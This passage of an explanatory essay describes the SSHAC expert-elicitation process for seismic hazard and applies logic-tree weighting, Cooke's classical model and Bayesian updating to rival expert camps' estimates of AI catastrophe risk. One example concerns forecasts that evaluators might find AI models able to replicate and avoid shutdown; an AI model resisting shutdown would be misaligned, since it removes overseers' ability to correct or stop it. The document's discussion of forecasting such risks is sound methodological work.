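A sponsor can use different levels for different parts of a study. For the bridge, the sponsor might study the ancient earthquakes at Level 3 and everything else at Level 1. The choice depends on how much an issue affects the hazard and how complex and disputed it is, as well as on money, regulation and public concern.

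The 1997 report concentrated on Level 4, although nobody had yet carried out Level 4's facilitated procedure in full. The NRC's 2012 guidance covered Levels 3 and 4, with particular attention to Level 3. Under the 2018 guidance, even a Level 1 study now needs a small team instead of a single integrator, along with at least two reviewers who follow the work as it proceeds. According to the NRC, many hazard studies, perhaps most, wouldn't qualify at any level.

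Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable for regulatory purposes, and many nuclear sponsors have come to prefer Level 3 because it is easier to manage. A Level 3 team usually has at least five members, who agree on one logic tree. At Level 4, each main part of the hazard model may have five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, and each expert or team produces a separate tree.

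### Who does what

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents a set of data and its limitations without promoting an interpretation |
| Proponent | Argues for a model and defends it under questioning |
| Evaluator | Judges all the relevant data, models and methods impartially |
| Integrator | Turns the evaluations into one weighted distribution |
| Participatory peer review panel | Follows the whole study and checks both the procedure and the technical reasons |

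At the first three levels, the same team evaluates the models and then integrates them. A team member can act as the proponent of a model they favour, provided that everyone knows about the change of role and the member returns to impartiality afterward. According to the NRC, some people who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and some proposed dropping them. The team's leader must remove a member who cannot stop taking sides.

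The SSHAC process is built on the premise that experts still have something to learn, whereas the interviewer in a traditional elicitation assumes that they already know enough to answer and only needs to draw out their probabilities. A SSHAC study relies on discussion, which was limited in Livermore's original study, to expose hidden assumptions.

### From the first workshop to the final report

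A Level 3 study has at least three workshops, which typically last three to five days and bring together 25 to 50 people. The integration team does most of its work between workshops.

1. **Data.** The hazard analyst may start with trial calculations to find out which inputs affect the result most. At the first workshop, resource experts present the data available on those inputs. The team can then ask for new measurements, if there is enough time and money.

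2. **Rival models.** At the second workshop, proponents debate their models in front of the team. The organisers try to put opposing views on the same topic next to each other. They ask proponents about the weaknesses of their arguments and how much support these have among other specialists. If a proponent can't attend, the team's leader should present that person's view.

3. **A preliminary logic tree.** The team meets to choose models, build new ones where necessary, and assign weights. The hazard analyst then calculates the results and tests how they respond to each branch.

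4. **Feedback.** At the third workshop, the team explains the preliminary tree and sees which branches matter most. The reviewers, who only observed the first two workshops, can now question the team directly.

5. **The final model.** The team revises the tree, presents it to the reviewers and writes the report after that meeting.

The NRC also tries to prevent experts from aiming for a familiar answer. If early results show the actual shaking strength, somebody who knows the plant's current design limit might adjust a model, perhaps unconsciously, to stay below it. Analysts can therefore show these results on a relative scale, for example by dividing every acceleration by the value that a reference model gives for a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The team can then see that one branch raises the shaking by, say, 40% without knowing whether the total exceeds the limit.

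In its final report, the team must list the data, models and methods it considered, including those it didn't use. It must also give reasons for the weights and for excluding any model, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. After each workshop, the review panel sends written comments and the team answers in writing. At the end, the panel states in a letter whether the study followed the rules and justified its technical choices, though the reviewers don't have to agree with those choices.

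### What happens when the evaluators still disagree

The committee wanted the experts to agree that one combined distribution fairly represents the range of views among specialists, but did not require them to agree about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues warn that a group under pressure to reach a consensus may negotiate one or defer to its strongest personalities, and so understate the uncertainty. They report in their 1998 article that experts with genuine scientific disagreements find it much easier to agree on such a distribution than on the science.

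At Level 4 of the 1997 procedure, each expert gives both their own view of the models and an estimate of how the whole informed community would see them. The facilitator shows the experts how their answers differ and asks for reasons. If their distributions hardly overlap, the NRC says they should discuss why, but nobody has to change an answer, so they may still disagree at the end.

The facilitator's last step is usually to give the experts' logic trees equal weight. Budnitz and colleagues say this makes sense if the experts are equally well informed and credible, and are either independent of each other or overlap to roughly the same degree. People who have read the same journals can't be independent, so the facilitator aims for equal overlap by giving everyone the same data and making sure they understand each other's reasoning. The case for equal weights therefore depends on the facilitator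 preparing the panel properly, although in practice it is hard to prove that the conditions hold.

The facilitator can weight experts unequally when equal weights would clearly misrepresent the wider field. The 1998 article gives the example of the expert mentioned earlier who was certain of intensity XII earthquakes. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that view 20%. But if the panel, including that expert, agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would support it, the facilitator can reduce its weight to 1%.

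An expert is an outlier in this sense only if they give an unusual answer and can't support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. This protects a well-supported minority view, although it leaves the majority to decide what counts as good support.

The project's sponsors also wanted this freedom. In their preface to the 1997 report, they object to "stiff adherence to an equal weighting scheme" because a single outlier could then determine the final hazard.

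The NRC's 2018 guidance is stricter about views the team considers indefensible, which it says to leave out altogether rather than include at a low weight for completeness. One reason is that a branch nobody believes can still have unexpected effects on the hazard. The earlier invented panel, with four experts at 1 in 100,000 a year and a fifth at 1 in 1,000, shows how large these effects can be.

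| Treatment of the fifth expert's view | Weight | Mean yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 20% | 1 in 4,800 |
| Share of support in the wider field | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Excluded as indefensible | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |

Even at 1%, the fifth expert's view supplies half of the mean, so excluding it halves the estimated hazard. The decision to call a view indefensible therefore deserves as much scrutiny as any weight in the tree.

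When experts find it artificial to give each model a fixed percentage, Budnitz and colleagues suggest "weighing" the models instead of "weighting" them. For example, to estimate the typical peak acceleration 10 km from a magnitude 6 earthquake, the experts can discuss what each model implies and where it is weak, then draw one probability curve for the acceleration itself. This avoids false precision about the models but makes it harder for an outsider to trace how much each one contributed.

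The 1997 report also requires someone to take responsibility for the result, so an analyst can't just collect numbers from experts, put them through a formula and disclaim the outcome. At Level 3, the whole team is responsible for the final logic tree, including the parts that only some members worked on. At Level 4, each expert remains responsible for their own assessment, and the facilitator is responsible for the combined distribution. The sponsor owns the study as property but doesn't decide its conclusions.

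### The process in practice

An early application assessed the volcanic risk to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. In a 1996 study, ten experts estimated how likely rising magma was to cut through the repository. Their combined mean was about 1.5 chances in 100 million per year, and the 90% range spanned about a factor of 90, from roughly 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. Analysts updated the assessment in 2008.

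The Swiss PEGASOS study applied Level 4 to earthquake hazard at the country's nuclear plants. Four teams assessed the earthquake sources, and five individual experts assessed ground motion. The experts produced separate logic trees, so the final model kept their disagreements instead of replacing them with one agreed set of weights.

The drawback was the size of the model. The NRC says the combined tree had 10²⁶ possible combinations of branches. A computer evaluating a billion of them every second would need about three billion years to finish. Analysts can shorten such calculations, but a complicated tree also creates more opportunities for mistakes.

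The new source model for the central and eastern United States, published in 2012, used Level 3 instead. It covered the region east of the Rocky Mountains, where Livermore and EPRI had disagreed. The study's tables recorded which data the team had considered and how far it had relied on each set. The model was meant to serve many nuclear sites, with local details added for each one.

After the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, the Commission asked the operators of every commercial US reactor to reassess their earthquake hazard. The operators used existing regional Level 3 studies or commissioned new ones for their sites. By 2018, every US nuclear power plant had based its assessment on a Level 3 study, and analysts had also used the process in Canada, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

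The shared regional model ended the embarrassment of having two official sets of results, but this doesn't prove that the new process makes independent teams agree. To test that, two teams would have to study the same site separately and compare their answers, and few sponsors would want to pay for the same expensive study twice.

Level 3 also makes it harder to see how disagreement among the experts affects the hazard. Its single tree shows how much weight the team gave each model, but not what each member would have chosen alone. A Level 4 study produces a separate tree for each expert, so an analyst can calculate the hazard from each tree and see how much the result depends on any one expert.

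### Cost, testing and the integrator's power

The process takes a lot of time. Level 3 calls for at least four formal working meetings, each usually lasting three to five days. These take 12 to 20 days, in addition to the workshops, calculations and writing. At Level 4, the facilitator meets each expert separately for two or three days at a time, so one round with five experts takes 10 to 15 days. Managing the project is at least a half-time job at either level.

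Supporters answer that a careful study lasts longer and is easier to defend. Sponsors who can't afford a Level 3 study can also add just one workshop to a Level 2 study. When new evidence appears, the NRC recommends a Level 1 study to check whether the old results still hold before anyone pays for a replacement. But following every rule doesn't guarantee approval. In a 2009 report on lessons from earlier applications, Hanks and colleagues therefore advised sponsors to choose the level with the regulator, advice the NRC endorses.

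A more fundamental objection is that nobody can check directly whether the final distribution is right. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the Swiss plants, raised this kind of objection in 2005, arguing that PEGASOS had greatly overstated the hazard because its method let the experts' uncertainties accumulate, and that its results conflicted with the record of past earthquakes. Roger Musson and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in PEGASOS, replied that his comparison with the record was faulty.

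The earthquake record can be used to test parts of a hazard model, such as the rate of small earthquakes, but it provides little evidence about shaking expected once in 10,000 years or less often. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the right distribution, and adds that the SSHAC process would be unnecessary if one existed. Confidence has to come from the quality of the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. These are good reasons to believe that the team hasn't overlooked an important model, but weaker reasons to believe that a weight should be 30% rather than 50%.

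The range of uncertainty may also be too narrow, because people tend to overestimate how much they know and the published models may not cover every possibility. The NRC asks teams to look beyond the literature if necessary but tells them not to add branches merely to make the range look wide, so teams have to judge where to stop.

That judgment is the hardest part of the process to defend, because an integrator who can exclude models and set weights might replace the experts' disagreement with a personal opinion. Budnitz and colleagues anticipated this and insisted that the Level 4 facilitator is not a "super-expert" who decides which scientific model is best. The facilitator starts from the panel's assessments and has to explain any unequal weights to the panel and to outsiders. The protection is weaker at Level 3 because the same team judges the evidence and sets the weights, although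 its members have to convince each other.

The reviewers provide only a partial check. They can object if the team has ignored a model or given poor reasons for a weight, but they aren't supposed to impose weights of their own. They also aren't entirely separate from the project, because the sponsor chooses the project manager, who chooses the overall technical leader and the chair of the review panel. In a small scientific field, the reviewers may know or work with members of the team. The NRC asks participants to disclose conflicts of interest, which makes favouritism easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

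The process therefore can't remove personal judgment, but it makes much of it visible. Someone who disagrees with the integrator can read the reasons for a weight, change the weight and rerun the calculation. Adding a model that the team excluded is harder, because they would first have to build the missing branch.

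## Where do the weights on each camp come from, and what do they mean?

Mixture weights strongly affect a model with one branch per camp. With the two camps of 2023, moving ten percentage points of weight to the concerned branch raises the overall risk by about two points. Weights can matter less in earthquake analysis. A European study, *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012), found that the weights had a smaller influence on the hazard once the team had selected its ground-motion models. The AI camps' results differ by a factor of 170, so the modeller has to justify the weights and know what they measure.

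### Three meanings of a 70% weight

A weight of 70% on the concerned camp could be the probability that the camp's model is right, the share of experts who belong to the camp, or a grade for how well its members forecast. The overall risk is about 14% in each case, but its meaning depends on the kind of weight. If the weight is a probability, 14% is the modeller's own probability of catastrophe. If it is a share of experts, 14% is roughly the average expert's estimate. If it is a grade, 14% is a blend that leans toward the better forecasters. Such a blend may predict well, but a grade isn't a probability of being right, since two forecasters can both earn top grades but two rival theories can't both be 90% likely to be true.

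A camp is "right" if its account of the world is true, for example that AI systems commonly develop dangerous goals and that society responds too slowly. The camp's weight is the probability that its account is true, and 20% is the risk of catastrophe if it is. "Right" refers to the account rather than the 20% because no outcome could show that 20% was the correct probability of a catastrophe that happens at most once.

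### Branches that overlap and branches nobody drew

A modeller who treats weights as probabilities relies on the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(concerned view is right) × P(catastrophe if it is) + P(skeptical view is right) × P(catastrophe if it is)

This holds only if the two views are mutually exclusive (they can't both be right) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right).

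The AI camps don't clearly meet either condition. If AI becomes dangerous only after 2100, the concerned camp is right about the danger and the skeptics about the timing. Overlap between branches also causes double counting. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, note that adding branches makes a logic tree more complete but also makes it more likely that two of them are really the same model. If a modeller splits the skeptics into superforecasters and domain experts, gives each group a branch with a 0.12% risk and weights the three branches equally, the overall risk estimate falls from 10% to 6.7% without any new evidence.

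Both camps could also be wrong. A modeller who gives this a 20% chance can add a third branch and give the two camps 40% each. The camps then contribute 8 percentage points to the overall risk, and the rest depends on the risk if neither camp is right. If that risk is 1%, the total is 8.2%, and if it is 50%, the total is 18%. Leaving out the third branch is equivalent to assuming its risk is 10%, the average of the two camps, which is hard to justify for a case that neither camp has described.

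Seismologists have argued over the same conditions for years. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that the branches of a real logic tree can be either mutually exclusive or collectively exhaustive. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answered that the problem arises only for people who think a branch might be true: "Models are never true, but some models are better than others." On this view, a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Exactly one of them must be the best, so the weights can be probabilities.

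Musson's definition makes the weights consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the weighted average is a good estimate. Suppose a modeller is 90% sure that the skeptics' model is the better of the two, but thinks that even the better model leaves out several ways a disaster could happen. The weighted average is 2.1%, but the modeller's own probability should be higher.

Researchers also disagree about what the spread of the branches means. According to Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Musson and McGuire hold that the weighted mean is the hazard and that percentiles of the tree make no sense. Abrahamson and Bommer use the percentiles to describe the hazard. Marzocchi and colleagues also favor using percentiles, and they explain why with an example about coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three,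 which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%.

A logic tree resembles the unknown coin, because one hazard applies to the site and the analyst doesn't know which. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore treat the branches as a sample of the estimates reasonable models might produce. The weights then have no specific meaning as probabilities, and they should account for similarities between models. Two AI camps would be a sample of two, far too small to show how the estimates from other reasonable models might be distributed.

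Someone who has to bet on a single toss of the unknown coin should still use the mean, 54%. An existential catastrophe is more like a single toss than a long series of earthquakes, so a weighted mean makes sense for AI risk as long as its weights are probabilities.

Seismologists still disagree about how to interpret the weights. OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, the manual of a widely used hazard program, describes the debate as ongoing since 2005, and in 2023 Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues were still proposing new interpretations in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*.

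### Equal weights, headcounts and judgment

Equal weights are the usual default. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) gives the main argument for them, that any other method of assigning weights introduces more uncertainty. But equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on whether the modeller applies them to camps or to experts. If every expert gets the same weight, each camp's weight is proportional to its size, whereas equal weights for camps ignore how many people are in each.

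A headcount only measures how opinion is split among the people who were asked. The 2023 study had 11 people in each group because its organisers wanted a balanced debate. If they had recruited 22 concerned participants and 11 skeptics, the average would have risen from 10% to 13% with no change in anyone's views. Even a full census of the field would be skewed, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety as a career than people who think the danger is remote.

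An integrator can instead set weights by judgment, as in a SSHAC study, and defend them in writing. These weights can be real probabilities, but they express the beliefs of one person or one team.

Weights could also be based on how well people predict each other's views. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Weights based on this skill would favor the skeptics. But predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and people who hold a common opinion can more easily guess what others think.

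### Cooke's classical model

The most developed way to grade experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. The analyst asks each expert "seed" questions from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

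The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of questions, p is the share of answers that should fall in a bin, s is the share that did, and the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

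Good calibration isn't enough, because an expert could achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore includes an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges:

information = average over the questions of Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

In this formula, r is the share of the whole plausible range that the bin covers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. In the invented example below, two experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each gives the same three values for every question.

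| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Weight | 70% | 30% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide but miss the true value four times in ten, when only one miss is expected. The calibration score falls steeply as misses increase. If B had missed six times, three on each side, the score would drop from 0.10 to 0.002 and B's weight to less than 1%. The narrow ranges could not make up for that, since information scores vary much less than calibration scores.

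Analysts usually add a cutoff and give no weight to experts who score below it. They choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. In practice, this leaves most of the weight with one or two people. Calleo found that about 75% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies had a calibration score below 0.05.

### Do scored weights beat equal weights?

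An early comparison by Cooke and Goossens found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two flaws in that test. It scored both methods by the same product of calibration and information that had set the performance weights, and it used the same questions, both of which favored performance weights.

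A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to check the pooled forecast. The first such tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method twice and found a significant advantage only the first time.

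Colson and Cooke argue that a test that leaves out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and each expert's weight depends on how well they predicted the tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, and the pooled forecast for heads is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the expert who favors heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pooled forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the missing toss always gets a 32% chance instead of 50%.

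Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the average calibration score was a little lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

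Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts might be due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which should make little difference if everyone is equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least on questions of the same kind.

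Both tests still compare the methods using Cooke's own measure, and Cooke co-authored both. Calleo used a different measure of accuracy in a simulation with eight experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new ones. Performance weights without a cutoff produced 16% to 19% less error than equal weights. With the usual cutoff, the result ranged from 6% less error to 1% more. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving weaker experts less weight, and removing them altogether can erase that benefit. In an AI model with two camps, a cutoff could also eliminate one camp, leaving only the other.

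Calleo's main concern is that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. An expert who fails to foresee a worldwide rise in terrorism will be wrong about many regions at once, and the score will count one mistake many times. For three studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each, Calleo estimates that the questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how one models the shared cause. Questions about AI benchmarks have the same weakness, since a change in the pace of one trend can affect all the answers.

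### How events should change the weights

Bayes' rule gives weights that are probabilities rather than grades. After an event, the modeller multiplies each camp's weight by the probability the camp gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new weight = old weight × probability given to the outcome ÷ sum of these products over all camps

Suppose two camps start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 60% and 30%. If it happens, multiplying each camp's weight by its probability gives 0.30 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 67% and 33%. If it doesn't happen, the camps' probabilities for that outcome are 40% and 70%, so the products are 0.20 and 0.35 and the weights become 36% and 64%. If both camps had given the event 20%, the weights would stay at 50% whether or not it happened.

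A rare event that only one camp takes seriously can change the weights a lot. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median probability that METR or a similar body would find AI models able to replicate and avoid shutdown was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. If both camps start with equal weight, such a finding would raise the concerned camp's weight to 96%, while its absence would lower it only to 43%. The participants didn't expect to change their minds that much. A skeptic could say that the finding would prove them wrong about AI abilities but not about whether humanity would survive.

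The skeptic has a point if the camp contains more than one view. In the next example, half of the skeptics expect slow progress, and the other half expect fast progress that society can manage. On average, they still give the event a 30% probability.

| View | Weight before | Probability given to the event | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 50% | 60% | 66.7% |
| Skeptical, slow progress | 25% | 10% | 5.6% |
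| Skeptical, fast but manageable | 25% | 50% | 27.8% |

The skeptics' total weight still falls to 33%, but only those who expected slow progress lose weight, and the other skeptics gain a little. The event was almost equally likely under the concerned view and the "manageable" view, so it is weak evidence about which of them is right. A modeller who grouped all the skeptics into one branch would see only the fall in their total weight.

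Evidence shifts the weights even less when camps agree about the near term, as *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* do. Suppose one camp gives each of a series of unrelated events a 50% chance, the other gives each 45%, and the first camp is right. After 20 events, the first camp's weight would typically rise from 50% to only about 53%. Reaching 90% would take about 440 events. The initial weights therefore stay almost unchanged for years, so the modeller needs a better justification for them than that evidence will eventually correct them.

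The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If the concerned camp gives a 5% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and the skeptics give 0.01%, ten years without one would lower the concerned camp's weight from 50% to 48.7%.

### Why weather forecasters can learn their weights

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the field maintain several risk models and combine them by Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Weather forecasters use this method to combine rival computer models, and the combined forecast is better calibrated and has narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

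A weather forecaster gets a new outcome every day. If one model gives rain a 60% chance each day, another gives it 30%, and the first is right, a month of independent days would typically raise its weight from 50% to more than 99%. A poor choice of initial weights hardly matters after that. The forecaster can also see when every model is wrong, for example if it rains on 90% of days. The weights alone wouldn't show this, because Bayes' rule compares only the listed models and would still give the 60% model most of the weight.

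No such record exists for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the events these models are designed to anticipate have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented. A modeller can use the same formula for AI risk, but the resulting weights will mostly reflect the starting weights. Jackson and colleagues also see value in running several models without averaging them, because a large difference between two results shows which assumptions matter most.

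### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some questions about AI now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

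| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the modeller treats the two groups as rival hypotheses and the four results as independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to give about 65, which would move the experts' weight from 50% to more than 98%. But all four results have an obvious common cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as one result of average strength gives a ratio of 2.8 and a weight of 74%, so the independence assumption affects the weight about as much as the forecasts do. With a weight of 74% and the tournament's medians of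 12% and 2.13%, the overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 9.4%, compared with 7.1% under equal weights.

The experts' advantage disappears across the full set of resolved questions, on which the two groups had nearly identical accuracy. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

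Later forecasts by other groups don't show the same underestimate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. On one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores near 90%, but the best models reached about 80%. One surprising result is weak evidence about anyone's view of the world, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of that miss, though some individuals might.

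### Should accuracy by 2025 count toward 2100?

The best argument for counting a camp's forecasting record is that its forecasts may all come from the same view of the world. Someone who expects the world to change slowly will underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, and may underestimate the danger from AI for the same reason. Cooke and colleagues' shuffling test also suggests that skill at judging uncertainty persists from one question to the next.

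The tournament's data give little support to that argument. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. If accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, weighting the estimates by accuracy gives roughly the same average as weighting them equally. However, these correlations cover all 38 questions, only some of which concerned AI.

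A more specific objection is that the resolved questions test the wrong part of the model. They measure how fast AI improves, but the two camps of 2023 differed mainly over what happens after powerful AI arrives. As an illustration, a modeller could transfer the 74% weight from the benchmark results to the concerned camp. Applying that weight to the whole branch raises the risk from 10% to 15%. Applying it only to the arrival of powerful AI leaves the risk at about 10%, because the camps' estimates for that step were close, at 88% and 90%.

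It seems more reasonable to apply most of the change to the step that the questions tested, and only a small part to the rest in case one general outlook produced both sets of forecasts. The sub-camp example also supports this split, since fast progress is evidence against skeptics who expected slow progress but hardly against those who expected society to cope.

Accuracy on short-term questions can also serve as a minimum standard. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested AI systems as a substitute for expert panels on cybersecurity risks that nobody can observe directly. They checked the systems on related questions with known answers and treated accuracy there as necessary but not sufficient for trusting their estimates of the unobservable risks. A modeller could apply the same standard to the camps, and lower the weight of one that does much worse than the other on questions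 both consider fair. Both the experts and the superforecasters would meet this standard on the tournament's results so far.

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If the two groups start with equal weights, a yes would raise the experts' weight to 90%, and a no would lower it to 48%. Like the benchmarks, though, this question is about how soon powerful AI arrives. Questions about how powerful AI systems behave and how well people control them would be better evidence on the step where the camps disagree.

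## When should a model report both results, and how can anyone decide from two?

A modeller who can't defend a weight for each camp can publish both results and leave the weighting to readers. This is most useful when the two results point to different actions and reasonable people would weight the camps differently. It is less useful when the result feeds into another calculation, which usually needs one number. A government that receives both results still has to choose one policy.

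### Four ways to show the split

The simplest report gives one number for each camp, such as 20% for the concerned camp and 0.12% for the skeptics. These numbers are easy to read, but they cover only one outcome and don't show any disagreement within a camp.

A family of risk curves covers more outcomes. A risk curve gives the chance of harm at least as bad as each level, just as a hazard curve does for earthquake shaking. In the 2023 forecasts, the concerned camp's median for existential catastrophe is more than half its median for any severe harm before 2100, while the skeptics' is less than one-sixtieth of theirs. Both curves together would show that the camps disagree most about the worst outcomes.

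A modeller can also plot the whole distribution of estimates for one outcome, which will have two peaks if the camps are far enough apart. This shows how much the members of each camp differ from one another. But the area under each peak is that camp's weight, so the modeller still has to choose weights. On a linear scale from 0 to 100%, the estimates of the 2023 skeptics would merge into a thin spike at the left edge, whereas a logarithmic scale would spread them across several powers of ten.

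An interval, such as "0.12% to 20%", needs no weights. However, readers who want one number will probably look at the middle, and the midpoint is 10.06%, the same as the equal-weight average. On a logarithmic axis, the middle is 1.5%. The ends also depend on the modeller's choices, since using the most extreme individual forecasts instead of the medians would give an interval from 0.0001% to 55%. A National Academies committee faced this problem when it reviewed a proposed US government bulletin on risk assessment. It agreed that single estimates can mislead and that agencies should present a range of plausible risk, but it found words such as "central" and "plausible" hard to define in practice.

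### From a worst case to a family of curves

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | AI could cause a catastrophe |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | Human extinction |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The concerned camp's 20% |
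| 3 | A best estimate | The median of all the forecasts |
| 4 | One risk curve | The camps' weighted average at each level of harm |
| 5 | Several risk curves | A separate curve for each camp |

Levels 0 and 1 don't help with this disagreement, because both camps accept that extinction is possible. A linear pool of the two camps is one point on a Level 4 curve. A family of curves belongs at Level 5, and so does a two-peaked distribution, which is a slice through the family at one level of harm. Two headline numbers keep one point from each Level 5 curve. An interval is harder to place, because its upper end is a Level 2 bound, but adding a lower end shows that experts disagree without showing how likely the values in between are.

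Level 5 normally includes weights, so that a reader can tell which curve has a 15% chance of being too low. A modeller who shows a curve for each camp but refuses to weight them therefore leaves the Level 5 analysis unfinished. That may be honest, but it leaves the reader to choose the weights, which is the hardest part of the work.

Paté-Cornell also considers when a full analysis is worth its cost. If every curve in the family would lead to the same decision, a simpler analysis is good enough.

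### Mean or percentile?

Earthquake analysts calculate families of hazard curves, but an engineer has to design a building for one curve. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005), McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs a single curve. They wrote that it fits modern interpretations of probability and is consistent with how regulators set safety goals and compare costs with benefits. For example, if a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the camps have equal weights, the mean probability of 10.06% gives an expected loss of about 101 units, which a percentile would match only by coincidence.

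Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer took the other side in the same year. They preferred a percentile because it specifies the analyst's level of confidence, whereas the mean doesn't correspond to any fixed level. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, note that the mean curve is often close to the median for fairly common shaking and climbs towards the 84th percentile or beyond for very rare shaking.

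The lognormal distribution shows why this can happen. If σ is the standard deviation of the hazard's natural logarithm, the mean lies at the 60th percentile when σ is 0.5 and at the 84th when σ is 2, so the mean automatically becomes a more cautious choice as experts become less certain. Supporters of the mean can regard this as an advantage, but an engineer may not notice the change.

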